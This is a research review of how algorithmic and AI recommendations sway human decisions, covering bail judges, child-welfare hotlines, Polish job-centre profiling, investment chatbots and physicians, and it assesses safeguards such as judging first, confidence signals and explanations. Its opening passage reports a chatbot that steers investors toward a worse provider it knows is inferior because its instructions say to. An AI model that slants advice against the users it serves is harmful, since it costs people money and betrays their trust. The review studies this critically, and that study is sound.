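Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. When the researchers asked the same model which provider was better without telling it to promote one, it was right 99% of the time, so the harm came from its instructions rather than a lack of ability.

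Although 63.7% of people chose correctly without advice, most probably just picked the lower percentage fee. Of those who had invested enough for B to be better, 88% chose it, but 72% of those for whom A was better also chose B. When the neutral chatbot promoted the right provider, the share of correct choices among people better off with A rose from 28% to 74%. When it promoted the wrong one, the share among people better off with B fell from 88% to 48%, so choosing well unaided gave little protection against bad advice.

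### Disclosure, human advisers and small stakes

Investors using the bank's chatbot were warned that another participant, representing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on which provider they chose. The warning had no detectable effect, although the confidence interval includes a benefit of up to about 9 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the worse provider. The warning did not specify which choice would earn the bonus. A notice such as "we earn more if you choose provider A" might work better, since people would know which advice to doubt. But Greubel and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Salvi and colleagues, in which explicitly labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

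Part of the chatbot's advantage over human advisers may come from better arguments. GPT-5 mini rated how persuasive the conversations were without being told who the adviser was. Its ratings averaged 6.2 out of 9 for the AI's advice and 4.7 for the humans' advice. The model may be biased toward its own style, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, produced similar results. The comparison with professionals is uncertain because only 200 investors received their advice. When the adviser promoted the worse provider, the difference between professionals and the chatbots was not statistically significant.

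*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from AI alone with advice from AI and a human adviser together. According to Greubel and colleagues, adding the human could make customers more willing to follow the advice. That is useful if the adviser catches errors, but an adviser who merely passes on the AI's recommendation could make it more influential without making it better.

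The Bayreuth experiment probably overstates how easily people would follow a chatbot with their savings, because participants had little reason to check its advice. Given the index's average growth, choosing the wrong provider cost an investor at most about 9 pence. With real savings, a small difference in fees can add up to a large loss over 30 years. Some people would take more care with such a choice, though others might find the fees too complicated to compare.

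The investors had some sense of the advice's influence. On a five-point scale, they rated it at 3.39 on average for both chatbots and 2.83 for lay advisers, which matches the order of the actual effects. These averages do not show whether the people who reported an influence were the ones whose choices changed. Investors could also feel influenced without knowing that the advice was slanted. Bad advice lowered satisfaction only a little, as with the hidden-objective advisers in the PNAS experiment. Users of the neutral chatbot rated their satisfaction with its advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

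## How far do algorithmic recommendations shift decisions by officials and judges?

The public tends to blame judges and officials for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, which may make the news, but not for detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble, since nobody ever finds out. A recommendation can therefore influence a judge even when it adds nothing to what the judge knows about the defendant, because it changes how an error will look afterwards.

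### A recommendation that added no information

Kentucky's courts provide an unusually clean test of how far recommendations shift judges' decisions. The state's algorithm adds up points for facts about a defendant. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains that in the version introduced in March 2011, a total of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. Judges already saw the scores. *Algorithmic Help* (2023), from the economics newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, reports that they also began to receive recommendations in June 2011, but only for defendants below a cut-off score.

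*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Invented figures for the share of lenient bail decisions can illustrate the logic.

| Defendant's score | Before June 2011 | After June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off (lenient recommendation added) | 50% | 68% |
| Just above the cut-off (no recommendation) | 46% | 47% |

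The share of lenient decisions rose by one point above the cut-off, so the share below it would probably have risen from 50% to 51% without the recommendation. The recommendation accounts for the other 17 points, an increase of a third. Albright actually estimates that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less costly to the judge. Suppose a judge releases a defendant whenever

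p × B < D

where p is the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime, B is the blame the judge would then face, and D is how much the judge minds detaining someone. If B is 10 and D is 2, the judge releases anyone with a risk below 20%. If a lenient recommendation reduces the blame to 8, the limit rises to 25%. Defendants with a risk between 20% and 25% now go free, although the judge's opinion of them is the same as before.

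Judges may be well aware of this but not write it down. Albright says only that the results are consistent with reduced liability. Other explanations remain possible. For example, some judges may have read the recommendations as a statement of what the state wanted.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found a similar effect in the opposite direction. Judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Defendants are no more dangerous just before an election, so the recommendations probably had more influence then because releasing someone against a recorded warning is hard to defend to voters.

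This seems to conflict with earlier research in which accountability reduced automation bias, cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). But it matters what people are accountable for. People who must justify how they reached a decision have a reason to check the evidence, while those who will be criticized only for a release that goes wrong have a reason to follow every warning, including mistaken ones.

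### Why courts often see little overall change

Many reformers hoped that risk scores would reduce the number of people in jail. In Kentucky, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessments mandatory, according to The Intercept (2020). But The Intercept also reports that the tools' limited success has been undercut by judges who appear to ignore the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, similarly concluded that the effects depend crucially on how judges use the tools.

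Risk scores can change individual sentences without detectably changing overall incarceration. In Virginia, where judges see a risk score when sentencing people for felonies, Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable reduction in incarceration or gain in public safety.

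Judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. Age is the clearest example. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises a risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than recommended may agree with the prediction but think it should not determine the sentence.

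The judges in Virginia appeared to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what research on complacency might suggest. A study that covered only the first few months would have overestimated the lasting effect.

Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores with real court decisions. A judge deciding on initial release received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, together with a recommendation in randomly selected cases, and decided the rest without them. The scores had little overall effect on the decisions. Randomisation makes this good evidence about that judge, but the trial included no others. If a tool led half of all judges to release 20 percentage points more defendants and did not affect the other half, the average effect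 would be 10 points, but a trial with one judge would show an effect of either 20 points or zero.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes research in which judges differed widely in how far they followed algorithmic recommendations, and followed them inconsistently across different kinds of defendant. It criticises earlier studies for assuming, without evidence, that people rely on such tools uncritically.

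### When judges overrule a good tool

Weak influence is good only if judges have sound reasons for overruling the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail decisions in a US city, using data that begin in October 2016. The researchers could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they developed new methods to estimate how accurate the overrides were.

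They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, of whom 20 would miss court or commit a crime. A judge who detains ten of the 100 at random will, on average, detain two of those 20 and eight people needlessly. A judge with useful private information might choose ten people who include six of the 20. By this standard, most of the judges would have made better decisions if they had followed the algorithm more often.

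The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A rule against overruling the algorithm would have constrained these judges too, so the average performance of all judges is a poor guide to how much discretion any one judge should have.

Judges in Virginia could defend their departures from the recommendations by citing aims other than preventing crime. That defence is weaker for bail, because the law directs bail judges to release most defendants while minimising pretrial misconduct, and does not let them pursue other goals. Bail judges may still give some kinds of misconduct more weight than the algorithm does. A judge who detains people to prevent a few violent crimes may look inaccurate if the measure counts a missed court date as being as serious as a violent crime.

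### Selective adherence

People may also follow a recommendation mainly when it fits what they already believe, which is called selective adherence. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, tested for this in the Netherlands. The experiments compared equivalent predictions from an algorithm and a human expert, alongside other evidence that should have made participants doubt the prediction. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed.

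The third experiment repeated the test with civil servants and found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no results from civil servants before the scandal for comparison. Officials may always have behaved differently from the general public, or may have known what the survey was designed to test.

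The experiments show no sign that people give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. They may still have followed both human and algorithmic advice too readily, as physicians did when given wrong advice about X-rays.

Selective adherence can turn even-handed recommendations into unequal treatment that an audit of the tool alone would not detect. For example, a tool might recommend releasing 60 out of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges overrule 10% of these recommendations for one group and 25% for the other, they release 54 people from the first and 45 from the second.

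Something like this may have happened in Kentucky. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study by Albright, which found that the gap between Black and white defendants grew after the state introduced its tool. Judges were more likely to overrule a low or moderate risk rating when the defendant was Black. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the tool more closely. This difference between counties would widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike, because a larger share of white defendants would come before judges who accepted the lenient recommendations.

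De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received some sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The study found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. This may be partly because a defendant's lawyer has reason to point out a recommendation that is too high but not one that is too low.

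### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study how staff responded to wrong scores in real cases. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children in each report. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. For a time, the system miscalculated some inputs, for example by entering zero where a family had a record. The researchers later calculated the correct scores.

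Staff chose different cases to investigate after they began using the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after, probably because the county investigates as many as it can.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score would make investigation mandatory, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score would make investigation mandatory, after the tool | 71% |
| Labelled mandatory, whether rightly or wrongly | 66% |
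| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The results supported their judgment, as the county offered services to the family in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

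The evidence that staff resisted scores that were too high is weaker. Except in the top band, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored cases with the same displayed score, as they would if they were following the display. Even in the top band, the 57% doesn't show that the label had no effect, because we don't know how often staff would have investigated equally risky reports without a label. Staff may therefore have protected children from scores that were too low better than they protected families from scores that were too high.

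Among reports whose correct score made investigation mandatory, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this to mean that the wrongly low scores did no harm. But the result is hard to explain if displayed scores caused the rise from 58% to 71%, because reports with a wrongly low score should then have stayed closer to 58%. Perhaps workers had learned which family histories led to high scores and acted on that even when the score was wrong. Or the fault, which did not occur at random, may have affected cases that were unusually easy to recognise as serious.

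De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff caught so many errors because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who have only worked with a score might be less able to tell when it is wrong. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, and the researchers are unsure whether that helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

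### Better decisions without following the score

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports and had a few minutes per family to decide whether to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score summarised family history, most of which the teams could look up themselves, and did not reflect the new allegation. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

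Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 43% to an increase of about 2%, so the result falls just short of significance at the 5% level. A combined index of six signs of possible maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was significant (p = 0.046), but the researchers had specified only the six components in advance, not the index. None of the components was significant at the 5% level, though all six moved in the right direction. In 11% of the cases assigned to the tool, the team tried to see the score but the system was unavailable, and those children fared about as well as the control group. This is fairly good evidence that the tool helped, but a second trial could easily find a smaller benefit.

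Grimon and Mills found that when teams had the scores, investigations shifted towards children who later came to harm and away from those who stayed healthier. The teams were not simply following the scores, which did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. They investigated about 30% of reports, with no detectable change in the total. Notes of the discussions suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, teams paid more attention to what the score left out, such as who was living in the home and what had recently changed.

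Counting how often teams agreed with the tool would have shown almost no influence. Agreement rates, switch fractions and the weight of advice all measure influence as movement towards the recommendation. But a score can also prompt people to ask a better question, and the answer may lead them away from the recommendation. This kind of influence could also make decisions worse, if a score draws a team's attention to a family's past and the team overlooks the present allegation.

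The scores may also have reduced a racial disparity. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, while teams with access investigated both groups at similar rates. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and the smallest groups in this comparison had about 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

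In Allegheny County, by contrast, investigations followed the scores more closely after the county adopted the tool. One likely reason is the mandatory label, which workers could not set aside for the highest scores without asking a supervisor. The teams in Colorado could freely ignore any score, and their training had warned them not to decide on the score alone. The counties differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that how closely people follow a tool depends partly on the rules for using it, not just on their opinion of it.

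### What a low override rate means

Clerks in Polish job centres rarely changed a computer program's profiles of unemployed people, though this is less clear evidence of deference than it first seems. From 2014 to 2019, the program used 24 questions to sort people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they did so in just under one case in 100. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the share below 4%.

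About a third of the unemployed were placed in the third profile, for which job centres offered very little in practice. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the system denied people a right of appeal, so a clerk's override was one of the few ways to correct a mistake.

But a low override rate, like a high agreement fraction, may only mean that clerks would have reached the same conclusions on their own. If they would have disagreed with the tool in a share d of cases and overruled it in a share o, then, assuming that they overruled it only when they disagreed,

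switch fraction (share of disagreements in which the clerk gave way) = (d − o) / d

With an override rate of 4%, the answer could be almost anything.

| Clerk alone would have disagreed | Clerk overruled the tool | Disagreements in which the clerk gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of cases | 4% of cases | 0% |
| 10% | 4% | 60% |
| 20% | 4% | 80% |
| 40% | 4% | 90% |

In the first row, the tool changed nothing, because clerks overruled it whenever they disagreed with it. In the last row, more than a third of all decisions followed the tool against the clerk's judgement. To find out which row is correct, researchers would need some clerks to choose a profile before seeing the result.

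Even the last row would not establish automation bias. Clerks may have accepted the result because they lacked time to consider it or feared trouble from their supervisors, the two reasons AlgorithmWatch gives. They also had to give a written justification for changing a profile, but not for accepting one. If a clerk saw 20 people a day, disagreed with the tool about four of them and needed ten minutes to justify each change, the justifications would take an extra 40 minutes a day. A clerk who accepted the tool's results to save that time would know that the tool was making the decision. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, so excessive trust is unlikely to be the main explanation.

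Clerks entered most of the answers themselves, by matching what a person said in an interview to options on a list. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that clerks sometimes used this step to resist the system and influence the result. A clerk who wanted someone in the second profile could choose the answers that led there and then accept the recommendation. The case would not appear in the override statistics, even though the clerk had decided the outcome.

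It is also unclear what would have counted as a wrong recommendation. The ministry had calibrated the formula to divide the unemployed in fixed proportions, originally 20%, 60% and 20%, without any statistical estimate of their chances of finding work. A Polish clerk who overruled it had no fact to check the decision against, unlike a pathologist who overrules an AI about a tumour. The country's audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. That is a reason to think clerks should have overruled it more often, but it doesn't show in which cases.

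High override rates are just as easy to misread. Hotline staff in Allegheny County declined to investigate 34% of the reports labelled mandatory to investigate, yet the tool still seems to have changed which families they investigated. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have made better decisions if they had overruled their algorithm less often.

### Time, information and blame

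The difference between 4% in Poland and 34% in Allegheny County probably has more to do with the workplace than with how the staff think. Both groups faced an obstacle to overruling the tool, but a hotline worker had just heard an account of a child in possible danger and could look up the family's records, so they had specific evidence to give the supervisor. A Polish clerk had a short interview, a list of fixed answers and a formula that the ministry kept secret, so it was hard to argue that a score was wrong.

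*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research concentrated on people's mental limitations and neglected factors to do with policy, the organisation, the profession and the technology. Local habits clearly mattered. AlgorithmWatch reports that although all job centres used the same program, in many of them the program's result effectively determined the decision, while in others it was just one part of a wider assessment.

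Blame can strengthen or weaken a tool's influence, depending on which error people fear being blamed for. A judge who wants to release someone has a reason to use a lenient recommendation because it offers protection from blame, whereas ignoring a warning exposes the judge to it. In Poland, clerks who overrode the tool risked questions from a supervisor, while those who accepted a bad result did not, because the person who lost out had little chance to challenge it. People in all these positions can follow a recommendation they already doubt, so teaching them to be more sceptical of algorithms would change little.

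Most of this evidence concerns tools that produce scores or categories, but officials are starting to use language models that write text. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in European welfare services, lists chatbots based on such models among the systems already in use. There seems to be no field experiment yet on how summaries or drafts from these models affect officials' decisions, so their effect can only be inferred from studies of the older tools.

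That reasoning gives some cause for concern about AI summaries. Hotline staff could correct a faulty score because they had their own view of the case, and the Colorado teams heard the full allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. A caseworker who reads a summary instead of the interview has no such independent view. An organisation would also find the effect harder to monitor, because a summary contains no explicit recommendation to overrule, so managers would not have even the ambiguous evidence of an override rate.

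## Which changes to the tool or the workflow reduce the effect?

Telling people to be careful has a poor record. Physicians with 20 hours of training on AI still scored lower when the AI's output contained planted errors, a warning about an adviser's bonus did not detectably protect investors, and taking an implicit association test first did not detectably weaken an AI's influence on hiring choices. Researchers have therefore tried changing what the tool shows, when and in which cases. These changes can also make people reject good advice, so a trial has to measure how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

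### Errors avoided and good advice lost

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and people accept 60% of its wrong recommendations and 90% of its right ones. If a safeguard lowers these rates to 30% and 80%, people accept three fewer wrong recommendations (3 instead of 6) but also nine fewer right ones (72 instead of 81).

If people always decide wrongly after rejecting right advice and correctly after rejecting wrong advice, the number of correct decisions falls from 85 to 79. The safeguard is then worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If p is the AI's accuracy, w the fall in acceptance of wrong advice and r the fall in acceptance of right advice, the two effects balance when

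harm of accepting wrong advice / harm of rejecting right advice = (p × r) / ((1 − p) × w)

| AI's accuracy | Wrong recommendations no longer accepted, per 100 cases | Right recommendations newly rejected, per 100 cases | Break-even harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 9.9 | 33 |

The same safeguard can therefore help users of a mediocre tool and harm users of an excellent one. It may still be worth using in cancer screening, where missing a tumour is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Rejecting good advice can also do less harm than the table implies. If doctors order another test after rejecting a correct diagnosis, and the result leads them back to it in six of the nine cases, only three decisions get worse.

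### Judging the case first

One safeguard is to make decision-makers record their own answer before the tool shows its recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can use the AI's answer. It should weaken anchoring, and it leaves a record of what the person thought beforehand.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group diagnosed written cases alone, then pasted their answers into the AI and could revise them. The other group saw the AI's analysis first. In both groups, the AI could then produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with a critique of each diagnosis.

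Physicians who judged each case before seeing the AI's output averaged 75% on their initial answers and 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the AI's output first averaged 85%, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Judging first took about a minute longer per case, but that difference was not statistically significant.

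This trial is better evidence of the drawbacks of judging first than of its benefits. It included no planted errors, and the AI alone scored 87%, so anchoring on its answer usually helped.

The physicians' answers also influenced the AI in the customised system. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. This happened despite instructions to the model to disregard the physician's input. A physician who receives such a second opinion may mistake a repetition of their own answer for independent confirmation. An obvious fix is to have the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

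*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the order with an AI that was wrong in roughly a fifth of cases. 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that physicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's, because more of them were "deferential" when they saw the AI's answer first. Among physicians who also received written explanations, the increase was 19 percentage points, but the physicians were divided among eight conditions, so this represents only about four people. The study also counted physicians as deferential if they missed every case the AI got wrong. Unaided, physicians put the right disease first only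 11.5% of the time, so someone who ignored the AI completely would still count as deferential about three times out of four.

The evidence that judging first protects people from wrong advice is therefore weak. Pesapane's team found almost no benefit among radiologists either. Judging first may also make good advice less useful, if people stop listening once they have made up their minds. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards.

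The stronger argument for having people judge before they see the AI's advice is that an auditor can then compare their first and final answers to see which decisions changed. This record is imperfect, since the committees at BancaMia decided differently just because they expected a score, but it is much better than a file containing only the final decision.

### Confidence signals

Qazi and colleagues followed their trial of planted diagnostic errors with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested a safeguard. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their general expectations, and a numerical rating with a traffic light for each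 case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9). FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* reports that participants were required to have at least ten hours of training on language models, so the cues seem to add something that training does not provide. This is the most direct evidence that changing a tool's display can reduce the harm from wrong advice.

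If the whole improvement came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points per case, roughly half of the 28-point loss per flawed case estimated from the group's earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and physicians. But the overall score does not show how much of the improvement came from rejecting wrong advice, whether the physicians also rejected some sound advice, or which of the two cues helped.

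A warning light will also look less reliable in ordinary use, where fewer recommendations are wrong. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Correct red lights per 100 cases | False red lights per 100 cases | Share of red lights that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 47% |
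| 1% | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% |

If a tool is right 99% of the time, doctors would soon learn that red lights are nearly always false alarms and might start ignoring them. Parasuraman and Riley described this kind of disuse.

The light also works only if the rating models catch the error. Models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistake. The light would then stay green on a wrong diagnosis and give the doctor an extra reason to accept it.

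### Disclosing how accurate the tool is

A simpler change is to tell people how often the tool is right. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had participants read transcripts of an old American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The researchers selected real GPT-4 guesses so that the AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and told only some participants how accurate it was.

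When people weren't told the accuracy of the 20% accurate adviser, it made their final guesses significantly worse than their first guesses. Disclosing its accuracy prevented this. With the 60% accurate adviser, people improved by similar amounts whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people had expected the AI to be good at the task, so disclosure mattered only when it corrected that expectation.

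Disclosing a tool's accuracy seems well worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but it mainly lets people safely ignore tools that are worse than guessing, which nobody should be using. Knowing that a tool is right 90% of the time gives people a good reason to follow it but doesn't help them find the 10% of cases it gets wrong. Separate accuracy figures for different kinds of case, such as blurred and sharp scans, would be more useful.

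### Explanations

Explanations ought to help people find errors, since a bad reason is a clue that the answer is wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how many percentage points lay people's accuracy changed by when they used the AI.

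| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each type of explanation that increased the benefit of right advice also increased the harm from wrong advice. Explanations apparently led people to follow the AI more often without making them better at telling when it was wrong. The extra harm from written explanations is uncertain, at 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3) after adjustment for differences between participants.

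Lay people still did slightly better overall with written explanations, because the AI was right in ten of every 12 cases. By these figures, written explanations would lower total accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time:

p × (13.4 − 8.6) = (1 − p) × (21.1 − 14.6), so p ≈ 0.58

An organisation that looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose to show the explanations, even though people who received wrong advice would be worse off and less likely to suspect the error. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, the written explanation often raised people's confidence in the wrong answer.

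The physicians responded differently. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, and wrong advice barely affected it. In MIT's account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe writes that clinicians performed best without an explanation. But the 8.1-point difference could be chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better.

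The physicians' resistance to wrong advice is also less impressive because they were right so rarely on their own that their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who swaps one wrong diagnosis for the AI's different wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but the accuracy score stays at zero. Written explanations clearly helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better than it did without AI.

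A field experiment on innovation proposals found a similar problem with explanations. Evaluators screened real entries to a social-impact competition alone, with a language model's recommendations, or with the same recommendations plus written rationales. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decision quality. Adding rationales made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve quality. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* adds that evaluators deferred more to incorrect AI recommendations when they came with rationales.

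*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, an earlier abstract of this research by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that evaluators with either kind of AI help outperformed those working alone. The comparison with unaided evaluators therefore seems to depend on the analysis, but both versions report that rationales increased compliance without improving quality. The researchers also judged the AI's decisions against those of independent human experts. Experts can be wrong about which new ideas will succeed, so some of the decisions counted as incorrect may have been good ones.

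*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests withholding the AI's rationales from people who screen proposals. That would make it harder for a rejected applicant, or a colleague reviewing the file, to find out why the AI recommended rejection. The organisation could instead keep the rationale and show it only after the evaluator has decided, though the paper's experiments did not test that.

Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. In a radiology experiment, Spitzer (2026) found that physicians were 7.2% more accurate when the model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave no explanation, and 9.7% more accurate than when the model listed several possible diagnoses. Some of this gain may have come from better advice, since asking the model to reason step by step also made its answers five percentage points more accurate than a simple prompt did. The researchers say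 the benefit of the format held up in further checks. A series of steps may also give a trained reader more places to spot a mistake than a smooth summary.

Much of the research on explanations does not measure safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust, of which 24 reported an improvement. More trust is an improvement only if the tool is reliable, but just six studies measured safety, with two positive results and two negative ones.

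### Citing sources

A tool can also cite documents that people can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), using CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

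The next table covers the cases in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to CORA's right answer | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When physicians thought a source supported CORA's answer, they switched to wrong answers almost as readily as to right ones. Only 23 cases in this group involved wrong advice, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk because a source that seems relevant can make a mistake more credible.

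The study does not show that sources make physicians follow wrong advice. The researchers did not randomly assign support, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Every physician saw sources, so the researchers could not compare the same answers with and without them. A better test would show sources for a random half of the answers, and sometimes attach a source on the right topic that does not support the answer.

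Following supported answers was also a sensible policy. In these disagreements, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where the physician saw support and in 50 of the 75 where the physician saw none. Requiring physicians to reject every unsupported answer would have prevented the two errors in the bottom row but also blocked 17 corrections.

Physicians in this study missed more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They turned down 61 correct answers that would have fixed their own mistakes, and gave up 17 correct answers of their own when CORA was wrong. CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the cases they saw, five percentage points more than the physicians achieved with its help.

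### Alerts that name no action

Some tools show people where to look without recommending an action. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested such alerts with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI showed the best move at critical moments. In others, it marked the same moments as important but suggested no move. In the rest, it gave no help.

Seeing the best move helped players most at that moment, but they played worse in the moves that followed. They had moved quickly and then struggled in a position they had not thought through. An alert alone helped less at first but led to better play afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of the recommended move from the alert alone, while weaker players got less.

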